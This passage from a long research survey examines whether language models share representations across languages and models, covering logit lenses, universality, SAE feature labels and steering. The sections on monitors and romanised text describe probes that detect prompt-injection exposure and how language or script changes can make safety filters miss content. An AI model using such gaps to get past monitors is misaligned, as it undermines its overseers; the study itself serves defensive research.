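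Qian and Scherrer call the signal an English default. These states came from prompts that asked for English, so the switch alone shows only that the request was present by then. Better evidence for a default is that requests for most non-English languages took effect later, mostly at layers 22 to 24, and in far fewer cases. If English is the default output language, the lens should show English words in the layers between, whether or not the concepts are English. A researcher could test this by subtracting the average push from the hidden state and applying the lens again.

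### Comparing the languages' hidden states

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, avoid the vocabulary altogether. They took 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages and, at each layer of mGPT and BLOOM, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each language's hidden states. For every token they then calculated the probability that it came from each of the nine distributions. A language's dominance score is the average probability it receives for tokens of the other languages:

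$$D(T) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{L\neq T} \text{average of } P(T\mid h) \text{ over tokens of } L.$$

In the middle layers, most scores were around 0.1, and English scored no higher than the other languages. Hindi scored highest, at up to 0.20, and Shani and Basirat can't explain why. They conclude that each language dominates only about 10% of the others' tokens, and that shared representations explain the models better than translation into one dominant language does.

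The first conclusion is doubtful. The nine probabilities add up to one, so if the distributions were identical, every language would score 1/9, or 0.11. Scores close to that suggest heavy overlap rather than weak influence. Network B would also produce overlap. Its middle layers contain English whatever the input, so the distribution fitted to its Italian sentences would coincide with the English one, apart from the tag for the output language. The method therefore can't detect a model that translates everything into English, though it can detect one in which Italian has its own region and some Italian tokens fall in the English region.

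The study does show that English has no special position among these regions in two models with fairly mixed training data. BLOOM's, for example, is about 30% English. This result is compatible with Wendler and colleagues' findings in Llama-2, whose training data was 90% English.

In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied this Gaussian method, the logit lens and the tuned lens to the same hidden states. The logit lens gave English the most probability, while the other two favoured the languages of the task. Each method is biased towards the result it gave. The Gaussians describe how the model represents text in each input language, and the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output. Bayazit and colleagues have no independent way to check which is right, and say that "the choice of probe is itself part of the claim".

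### Training without English

Changing the training data avoids some of these problems. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, a study that first appeared in November 2025, trained small models on five languages, with the share of English ranging from 90% down to an equal 20%. They trained another on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They then fitted cross-layer transcoders, the tool that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave each feature $f$ a multilingual score:

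$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l} p_l(f)\log p_l(f),$$

where $p_l(f)$ is the proportion of the feature's activations that occur in language $l$. The score is 0 if the feature fires in one language only and 1 if it fires equally often in all five.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. This pattern held for every mixture, and in the model without English the score peaked in layers 5 and 6. This is good evidence that a model can develop shared features without a dominant language, and without English in particular. It is weaker evidence about what happens in the model trained on 90% English, because Network B's English features would also fire for every language and get a high score.

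In Harrasse and colleagues' models, other languages' features overlapped with English ones by 77% to 84%, and the overlap grew with the share of English in training. The other languages overlapped with one another by 89%. If they all reached the middle layers through English, one would expect them to overlap with English at least as much as with one another. Harrasse and colleagues describe English as a point of convergence, which fits a bias toward English that grows with exposure to it. Their models have at most 178 million parameters, although a Llama model with a billion parameters gave a similar curve.

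### Telling the accounts apart

Dumas and colleagues' averaged concepts can't distinguish the two accounts, because in Network B all five languages would supply the same English word. The table lists observations that could distinguish them.

| Observation | Neutral | English-leaning | English pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sei stanco" and "siete stanchi" in the middle layers | different | different | the same |
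| "Molla" into French, without context | "ressort" | "ressort", perhaps less reliably | sometimes "printemps" |
| Lens after subtracting the push towards English | no language leads | English leads slightly | English leads |
| Steering vectors from enough sentences in each language | equally good | English better | equally good |

The first two rows are the most useful because they don't depend on the lens. Some evidence already exists on distinctions that English lacks. Brinkmann and colleagues report a shared feature for grammatical gender, and an English translation would lose most of what it represents because English nouns have no grammatical gender. This counts against a complete pivot, though the model might carry gender alongside an English sentence and use it only when writing the output.

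Translation through English is easier to study when it happens outside the network. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that could call a translation tool and often translated a task into English before acting. Removing the tool made the agents' behaviour less consistent across languages, and the effect was larger for models that had used it more. Nobody can yet remove a translation step inside a network as cleanly, or be sure that one exists.

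Neutral and English-leaning representations differ in degree, by how much closer the concepts are to English than to other languages. The figures for this from Schut and colleagues and from Harrasse and colleagues vary with the model and its training data. For a model as a whole, the difference between leaning towards English and pivoting through it is also one of degree. Any particular distinction either survives the middle layers or doesn't, but one model may lose some distinctions and keep others.

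Even for a single distinction, the boundary between an English intermediate and a language-neutral one is less sharp than the example of Network B suggests. English can express the difference between "sei" and "siete" with a few extra words, and a network could attach a "plural" mark to its "you". With enough such marks, the intermediate would keep everything that the other languages express, and describing it as annotated English or as a neutral code with English names would lead to the same predictions.

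## Representations shared by separately trained networks

Universality is the claim that separately trained networks arrive at the same representations. Sharing within one network neither implies universality nor follows from it. Harrasse and colleagues found many multilingual features in the middle layers of all their models, but this doesn't show that the models learned the same features, because a model can share features among its own languages without having any in common with another model.

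Suppose one network translates everything into English and another translates everything into Chinese. Each has a single representation for all its languages. But Chinese has different words for "you" when speaking to one person and to several, so the Chinese-based network keeps a distinction that the English-based one loses, and no map from the English-based representation can restore it. Conversely, two networks with Network A's design might match perfectly after a rotation, although each keeps English and Italian in separate blocks.

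Doshi and colleagues found universality without shared directions in small transformers trained on their two artificial languages, which share only the upper levels of their grammar. Two transformers trained on one language each had similar geometry in their middle layers, much like a single transformer trained on both. The researchers then trained a probe to detect a symbol that both grammars use, using the single transformer's hidden states for one language, and applied it to the other language. The probe transferred poorly when no training sentence mixed the languages, however much data the transformer had seen. It began to work when the researchers replaced some phrases in the training sentences with their translations. This required a roughly fixed value of $\epsilon P$, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of phrases replaced and $P$ is the number of training sentences, so halving the fraction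 doubled the number of sentences needed.

These artificial languages have no words in common. Transfer was also close to guessing in Kallini and colleagues' models without vocabulary overlap. Real languages share names, digits and borrowed words, which may have the same effect as mixed sentences. That could be why Shao and colleagues found that removing mixed-language documents had little effect on XNLI.

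### The map between two networks

Two separately trained networks have no common coordinates, so comparing them always involves a map from one to the other, even if that map is only implicit in a similarity score. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes universality as convergence "up to some transform". The strength of this claim depends on which maps the researcher allows.

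| Maps allowed | What a perfect match means |
|---|---|
| Relabelling the units | every unit has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs |
| Rotations | inputs lie at the same distances from one another |
| Invertible linear maps | a linear probe can read the same properties from both |
| All invertible maps | both networks tell the same inputs apart |

Two networks can place the same inputs at different distances from one another just because they started from different weights, so a strict claim that they share a representation can fail for an uninteresting reason. Many networks compute their output as $Wh$, a matrix times the last hidden state. For any invertible matrix $V$, a network with hidden state $Vh$ and output matrix $WV^{-1}$ gives exactly the same answers, so no amount of task data can distinguish them. *From Plato to Aristotle* studies this in a linear autoencoder, which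 compresses its input and rebuilds it using only matrix multiplications. With plain gradient descent, the differences between random starting weights persisted, and none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed closely on CKA at any sample size. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, agreement became reliable from 4,096 training examples.

A loose claim that two networks share a representation is easy to satisfy, because a flexible map can produce a match by itself, as it did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. The researcher must at least test the map on new inputs.

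*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes a more demanding test called model stitching. The researcher runs the first layers of one network, applies a fitted linear map to their output, and feeds the result into the last layers of another network. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined image networks trained on two different datasets in this way, and the combined network still performed well. The early layers were more interchangeable than the late ones. Unlike a similarity score, stitching shows that one network can use another's hidden states, although the fitted map may account for some of the combined network's performance.

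### Matching single neurons

The oldest approach is to look for matching units. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues matched units between image networks trained from different random starting weights, and found that only some features recurred reliably. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality, the general claim that analogous features and circuits form in different models, but called it speculative.

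Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether the same neurons appear in five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. They correlated the activations of every pair of neurons from different models over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some switch off attention heads, and others change how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Disabling them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

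A few neurons recur across models and matter, but most have no counterpart. This doesn't show that the models represent different things, because matching neurons one to one can miss information that both models contain but spread over their neurons in different ways. Comparing sparse features instead may not settle the question. Even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different features, so a failed match between two models may come from the autoencoders.

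### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make a much larger claim. They propose that networks trained for different purposes, on different data and even on different kinds of data, such as text and images, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. The argument has four premises:

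1. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer to choose from.
2. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to find it.
3. Networks prefer simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly, so extra capacity doesn't lead them to needlessly different ones.
4. The best representation reflects which events in the world tend to occur together.

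For the last premise, they derive a result in an idealised world. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and text and images are both perfect records of it, with exactly one sentence and one image for each event. A network learns to tell whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time or were picked at random. With enough data and under mild conditions, its vectors satisfy

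$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two occur close together. The logarithm measures how much more often they do so than they would by chance. Because both records are perfect, these probabilities are the same for text and images. The dot products are therefore the same apart from the constant $c$, which makes all distances between events the same in both networks.

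The premise about tasks is weaker than it looks, because more tasks narrow down the functions a network can compute but not necessarily the hidden states it uses to compute them, as the matrix $V$ shows. Huh and colleagues recognize this problem, so they also appeal to simplicity. The effect of weight decay on the linear autoencoder suggests that a preference for simple solutions can solve this problem, at least in a very simple network.

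The biggest idealisation is the assumption that each kind of data records the world perfectly. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Languages also differ in what they can express, though less than images and text do, so networks trained on English and Italian should converge at most on what both languages express.

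The result also covers only one family of training objectives. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that in a similar idealised world, two common objectives lead to different distances between inputs, although both rank all pairs of inputs in the same order. Even this more limited agreement failed in real image networks. Of 64 pairs trained with the two objectives, none agreed closely on which images were neighbours.

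Huh and colleagues' main measurement compares language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. Their score, mutual nearest neighbours with $k = 10$, is the average fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models share, counting an image and its caption as one item. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the score only reached 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten, where chance would give 0.1 neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that there is also no consensus on what the models are supposed to be converging on.

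### Neighbours without distances

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of language and vision models, calibrating every score by shuffling. Calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its score from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, but left it near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that as models improve, they increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart the items are, and that there is little evidence of global convergence. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one because networks with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse is not true.

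*Back into Plato's Cave* argues that even the agreement on neighbours is coarse. When each item's ten nearest neighbours were compared, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 captioned images to 0.008 among 15 million. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be a car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Overlap between two language models, or between two vision models, stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In another test, six language models were given long captions of photographs and ordered the photographs within each category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for universality is therefore much stronger among language models given the same text than between language models and vision models.

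#### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap mixes up two differences, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a measure that is global but ignores distances. It joins all 1,024 items in each model by the shortest possible set of 1,023 links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, the overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did.

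They then make both measures sensitive to distance by giving each shared neighbour or link the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter.

| $\tau$ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
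| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You et al. conclude that relations between items converge both locally and globally, and that distances converge much less. The scores fall as $\tau$ shrinks, but this isn't strong evidence for the claim about distances, since any mismatch lowers the scores if $\tau$ is small enough. The figures roughly fit typical differences of 10–15%. Whether that counts as agreement depends on how much distances vary. Better evidence for the claim is that the scores also rise less with model size as $\tau$ shrinks.

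#### Ordering the criteria

*From Plato to Aristotle*, published in October, tries to reconcile these studies by ordering their criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes it also passes the other. Matching all distances is stronger than matching their order, which is stronger than matching each item's neighbours. Two networks with the same order of distances also have the same spanning tree, but networks can have the same neighbours without having the same tree, and vice versa. A pair of networks can therefore pass one study's test and fail another's without contradiction.

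A spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. The paper also re-examines the evidence and finds that these links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. The global measure used by You and colleagues is thus mostly a local one. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but their match rate had no established trend with model size.

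The evidence against global convergence is also weaker than it seemed. Gröger and colleagues calibrate the best CKA score over all pairs of layers. The table gives the rank correlation between that score and model size in four families of language models, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
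| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

CKA's null baseline is highest in layers whose hidden states vary in many directions, and these layers set the threshold even when the best real match is elsewhere. If their baseline grows with model size at least as fast as the real score, calibration can remove or reverse the trend. Shuffling is still a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but the calibrated scores are hard to compare across model sizes. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end, calibration did not change the direction of CKA's trend in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

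Neighbour overlap is also open to doubt. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values in the hidden states before comparing them. When *From Plato to Aristotle* left out this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the trend in neighbour overlap reversed from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. This result covers only one family of models, but a convergence that depends on how researchers treat outliers needs more checking before anyone bases a theory on it.

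### Translating without paired examples

All these comparisons rely on pairs, such as an image and its caption. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They tried to translate one text encoder's vectors into another's without running any training text through both. Each encoder turns a text into a single vector.

Each encoder processed a different million passages, all from one dataset of questions and Wikipedia answers. A further network, vec2vec, then learned to translate in both directions under three main requirements:

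- Another network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should fail to do so.
- Translating a vector there and back should leave it nearly unchanged.
- Translation should preserve the dot products between vectors.

Without pairs, vec2vec can use only the shapes of the two clouds of vectors. If both clouds were perfectly round, any rotation would meet all three requirements, but nearly all of these rotations would give wrong translations. Correct translation therefore requires the clouds to have the same distinctive shape. Translating correctly without pairs is a stronger test than fitting a map to known pairs, because a flexible map can memorise the pairs.

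Jha and colleagues tested the translations on new passages, in batches of 8,192. When the encoders came from different pretrained models, the real vector closest to the translated one belonged to the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, compared with almost never without translation. Three of the encoders were built on BERT, and their vectors matched 99% to 100% of the time even without translation. Their agreement probably reflects this common starting point, so it is poor evidence of convergence.

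They also report the average cosine similarity between a translation and the correct vector, but a high score is little evidence that the translation is accurate. For one pair of encoders, their translations scored 0.87, while a rival method scored 0.85 even though the vector closest to its translation was almost never the correct one.

On medical records, which differ greatly from the training passages, vec2vec found the right match between 1% and 60% of the time for encoders from different pretrained models. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs, and removing any one of the requirements they tested reduced accuracy to zero. A translation may therefore fail because of the method even if the encoders share a common shape, although success is hard to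 explain without one. Jha and colleagues conjecture such a shape only for networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data. Their encoders are all designed to place similar texts close together, so the hidden states of ordinary language models may match less well.

The corresponding test for languages would use one encoder trained only on English and another trained only on Italian, with unrelated texts. Earlier researchers did something similar with single words, but they typically relied on overlapping vocabularies, according to Jha and colleagues. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* needed parallel sentences to fit its rotation.

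### How much common training data explains

Developers train most large models on much of the same web, which may be enough to explain why the models agree. *Back into Plato's Cave* describes the coarse agreement between text and images as "expected from overlapping internet data".

Training on the same data doesn't make networks agree on everything. Nearly all neurons failed to match across Gurnee and colleagues' models, which differed in their random seeds. Such models can still agree on which inputs are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* measured neighbour overlap on collections of 256 to 16,384 images or their captions. Judging by the median rate of decline, overlap fell as the collections grew by only about 4% for Pythia models with different seeds, by 58% for pairs of different vision models, and by 91% between vision and language models. Models with the same design and data thus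 agree even on fine distinctions. But the other pairs differ in design and objective as well as data, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the agreement comes from the data.

Doshi and colleagues showed that two networks can develop similar geometry without being trained on the same text. They trained transformers separately on languages with no words in common. However, they gave both languages the same upper grammar, so the data had a common structure even without any common sentences. Real languages have a common structure too, because people write about the same things in all of them. An English and an Italian model may have similar representations because both have learned something about the world, or because English and Italian speakers choose similar topics and describe them in similar ways. Similarity between the models isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

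To find out whether separately trained models have similar representations because they share training text or because their texts describe the same things, researchers would have to vary the data while keeping the design and objective fixed. They could train pairs of models on the same English text, on different English text from the same sources, on English and Italian text without any translations, and on English and Italian text about different subjects. If agreement falls mainly when the two models are no longer trained on the same documents, it comes largely from common text. If it falls only when the subjects differ, the models agree because their texts describe the same things.

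## Using a feature label or steering direction in another language

If languages share a representation, then labelled features, steering directions and monitors (probes that check a model's hidden states for problems) developed in one language should also work in another. But a feature that fires on English threats may not fire on Swahili ones, a monitor's threshold may be wrong for the second language, and a steering direction may change more than it should.

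### Monitors

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that transfer well between English and Chinese. They detect a model's exposure to indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent will read, such as a web page. A probe trained on English hidden states of Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.975 in English and 0.940 in Chinese. One trained on Chinese hidden states had an AUROC of 0.976 in Chinese and 0.953 in English.

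A monitor also needs a threshold, and AUROC can be high in both languages even when no single threshold works well for both. To test whether the English monitor works in Chinese, a researcher would have to set the threshold on English data, then count the missed attacks and false alarms in Chinese.

Transfer also depends on the layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that in Llama and Gemma, languages share safety-related SAE features most in the middle layers, but the safety signal is strongest in late layers. In Llama's late layers, the Jaccard overlap between two languages' features for harmful content was at most 0.081. The layer with the best English score may therefore transfer badly. Transfer can also be asymmetric. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recognise grammatical English worked to some extent in six other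 languages, including Japanese and Chinese, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

### Serbian in two scripts

Researchers usually have a language model label each SAE feature based on the texts that activate it most. Public directories like Neuronpedia publish these labels, such as "musical instruments". If most of the texts are in English, the label describes what the feature does in English, but it doesn't include that qualification.

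Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such labels on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic script. A program can convert one script into the other letter by letter, so both versions of a sentence have the same words and meaning. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and recorded which SAE features in Gemma 3 27B fired at the last token of each text. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap across all layers.

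| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian Cyrillic and the same sentence in Serbian Latin | script | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian Cyrillic and the same sentence in Russian | language | 0.50 |
| English and a Russian paraphrase | script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and an unrelated Russian sentence | all of these, and meaning | 0.13 |

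Changing the script affected the features less than rewording the sentence did. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier study with only 30 sets of sentences, found the same. In that study, the features for the two scripts had an overlap of 0.58 for the same sentence and 0.28 for unrelated ones, and Karne concluded that the features are largely independent of script.

The overlap of 0.39 is the best evidence here for shared meaning, because an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase have almost nothing else in common except their topic and, often, the same digits. A stricter baseline would compare sentences that match on topic and digits but differ in meaning.

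#### Testing the labels

Karne then asked whether single features behave as their labels suggest.

1. Select the features that fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence.
2. Look up their labels on Neuronpedia, and keep only those that name a topic or meaning.
3. Check whether each feature also fires on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. Every failure counts as a miss.

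| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to fire on Serbian text 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as on reworded English. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

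The factor of four probably overstates the difference between languages. Karne selected features that fire on English and Russian, which favors those two languages, and therefore treats the Serbian figures as upper bounds. One could check this by selecting features on English and Serbian instead and counting how often they miss Russian. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, since neither script was used in the selection. The features missed the two scripts almost equally often at layer 16, but by layer 53 they missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin.

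#### Why both results can hold

The high overlap and the frequent misses are largely the same fact. If two texts activate equally many features, a Jaccard overlap of $J$ means that the fraction of one text's features that also fire on the other is

$$\frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

An overlap of 0.50 between Russian and Serbian therefore means that a third of the features active on a Russian sentence are inactive on its Serbian translation. Even the overlap of 0.73 between the two scripts leaves 16% of the features inactive. These overlaps are impressive for a claim about the whole set of features, because unrelated sentences share far less. But someone relying on one feature to detect a particular kind of content may find it unacceptable to miss a quarter of the cases.

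A miss can also have causes other than the label failing to generalise. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of cases, the label at least partly described the texts that most activated the feature, but the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the missed sentences. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" had fired on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It did not fire on the Cyrillic version, but this is no evidence that it misses emergency preparedness in Serbian, because the label was incomplete to begin with. Karne did not make the same check on sentences where the features fired, so we can't yet calculate how often they miss the concepts in their labels. The results were also about the same when Karne kept features whose labels describe spelling or formatting, so the figures measure how consistently features fire, whatever their labels.

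The SAE may also exaggerate the failure. It sets a feature to zero whenever its value falls below a threshold, so a feature that is only slightly weaker in Cyrillic can disappear. The values before thresholding would show whether this happens. Karne raises the possibility that a more general feature fires in place of the missing one, in which case the count overstates what the model has lost.

Karne's explanation is that features work best on the kinds of text the model has seen most. English makes up 40–45% of the pages in a large web archive, Russian 6–7% and Serbian under 0.3%, and a 2016 estimate puts about 70% of Serbian use in Latin script. At most layers, the rarer the kind of text, the higher the miss rate. With only four kinds of text, this match could be a coincidence, but meaning and grammar can't easily explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Cyrillic text splits into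 about 15% more tokens, but differences in token count accounted for only 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts.

### Romanised text

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, seem to contradict the Serbian result. They converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and compared the neurons and SAE features associated with each version in language models. The overlap between the native and romanised versions was usually below 0.3, and between the romanised version and English it was near zero. Larger models gave similar results even though they could translate romanised text fairly well.

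But Verma and colleagues studied only units that fire much more often in one language than in others. This excludes features that fire equally in all languages, which are the kind that could carry a shared meaning. Their result shows that the features a model uses to recognise Hindi depend heavily on the script, but not that the model represents the content of a Hindi sentence differently when it's in Latin letters. Another difference, which Karne points out, is that machine-romanised text is largely artificial, while people write Serbian in both scripts.

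If a developer uses a Hindi feature to decide when to apply a Hindi safety filter, the feature will probably miss romanised Hindi, and the filter won't be applied. Verma and colleagues suggest that some attacks that get past a model's safeguards by changing the language or script may work for a similar reason.

### Steering in languages that played no part in the search

A steering direction is a stronger test than a label because it has to change what the model does. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for a direction for informal language in Gemma 2 9B. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences that used the same words literally and as slang, such as "there was a big fire" and "that movie was straight fire". This prevents a feature from succeeding just by recognising slang vocabulary.

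For each language, the researchers listed the 100 features that fired most disproportionately on slang uses compared with literal ones. At layer 20, ten features were on all three lists, 30 were on two and 210 were on only one. Ten is a small number but well above chance. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the three lists had 0.74 features in common on average and never more than seven.

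They then averaged the directions of the ten shared features and added a multiple of the average to the hidden state while the model completed sentences. Adding more made the output less formal in the three original languages and in six others, including Japanese, Thai and Amharic. The correlation between the amount added and the formality of the text ranged from −0.33 to −0.51. Directions made from random features, tested only in English and German, had almost no effect.

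This is good evidence that one direction influences formality in many languages, but weaker evidence that the ten features are special. Directions built from features on only two of the lists also made the output less formal in the third language, so a feature can control formality in a language without ranking highly there. The number of features on all three lists may therefore understate how much the languages share.

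As a side effect, about 10% of the completions switched to another language, mostly English, and this happened more often when the researchers steered towards informality. An English slang completion of a Georgian sentence would score as informal without showing any control over Georgian, so it would be worth recalculating the correlations without these completions. Another language model judged formality, and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80 in German but only 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked its scores in the other five new languages. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared space may be partly "an English-anchored hub", which would fit the switches to English.

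Comparing a steering direction from another language with one found in the target language makes it easier to judge how well the transfer worked. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports results for both. Directions from other languages raised the average rate of the intended kind of figurative language from 12.1% to 20.4%. In English, Spanish and German, they often worked as well as directions found in the language itself. In Bengali they helped, but consistently less than Bengali's own directions, a shortfall that the improvement alone would not have revealed.

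#### When the SAE is the problem

A direction taken from an SAE may fail in another language because of the SAE rather than the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this by training two sets of SAEs with the same design and the same amount of text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on Wikipedia in 21 languages. It then uses them to steer Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to answer in a different language from the prompt. Steering with the multilingual SAEs was better at both producing the right language and preserving the content on Gemma, with smaller gains on Llama.

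The paper also proposes a way to choose the layer in advance. For each language, it takes the average SAE code and subtracts the average for all the other languages. It then correlates the resulting vectors with one another. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations for $N$ languages, the separability of the languages at that layer is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}.$$

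When $s$ is near zero, all the vectors lie along a single line, so steering towards French also steers towards several other languages. The paper recommends layers where $s$ is about one half, which gave the best results overall. An existing set of public SAEs for Llama had very low separability at every layer and was almost useless for steering. The model's own hidden states separated the languages better, so the SAEs had lost a distinction present in those states.

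The paper calls $1-s$ multilinguality, but its interpretation of this quantity as structure common to all the languages is doubtful. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the others, so some weighted sum of the vectors, with all weights positive, is zero. The vectors therefore can't all point the same way, and a high $1-s$ means that one contrast divides the languages into two groups. This is not evidence of shared meaning, though the rule may still be useful for choosing a layer.

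#### Predicting side effects from geometry

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, try to predict when changing one language will affect another. They studied all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of translated words, such as an English noun and its French equivalent. They then compared these directions using the inner product

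$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top \Sigma^{-1} \gamma',$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. This adjusts for the fact that the vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. Most directions that had no language in common were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions tended to involve related languages.

Marinov and colleagues infer that a safety filter developed in English may partly carry over to Spanish or Portuguese but less well to more distant languages. This is plausible, but they did not test any filters, and it doesn't follow from the geometry of their directions, which distinguish one language's words from another's. A filter depends on a direction for harmful content, which could be the same in English and Spanish even if the two language directions were perpendicular. Adding the language directions to the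 model's state changed the log-odds of individual words as expected but gave little control over the text it generated. All eight languages use Latin letters, so the study did not test the effect of script.

### Features whose removal harms one language

If a feature is shared, removing it should harm the same ability in every language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that fail this test. For each of ten languages, they ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on average in that language than in the others. They then removed the directions of the two highest-ranked features from the hidden state and measured how well the model predicted text. Predictions became much worse in that language and changed far less in the others.

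In one exception, removing the top French features from Gemma 2 2B also harmed Spanish in some layers, though it hardly affected Japanese. In six of those layers, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. A researcher who relied on the name "French feature", or who checked only Japanese, would have concluded that the feature affects French alone.

These results are compatible with the steering experiments, because a model can use one direction for informality in many languages and another for writing French. Deng and colleagues also chose features for being specific to a language, so their results can't be used to estimate how many features are specific or shared. The results do show that sharing is a property of individual features, so finding one shared direction doesn't justify assuming that the next will be shared.

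Deng and colleagues also used the features to limit side effects. An ordinary steering vector changes every token, including tokens in languages it is not meant to affect. Theirs changes only tokens where the features of the language to be replaced are active. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised the success rate for continuing a text in French from 92.6% to 96.7% and lowered the average prediction loss on other languages from 4.5 to 4.2. For Chinese, the loss fell from 5.2 to 4.3, but the success rate also fell, from 84.7% to 71.9%. If the features depend on script as much as Verma and colleagues found, the method may fail to act on romanised text.

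### What to report

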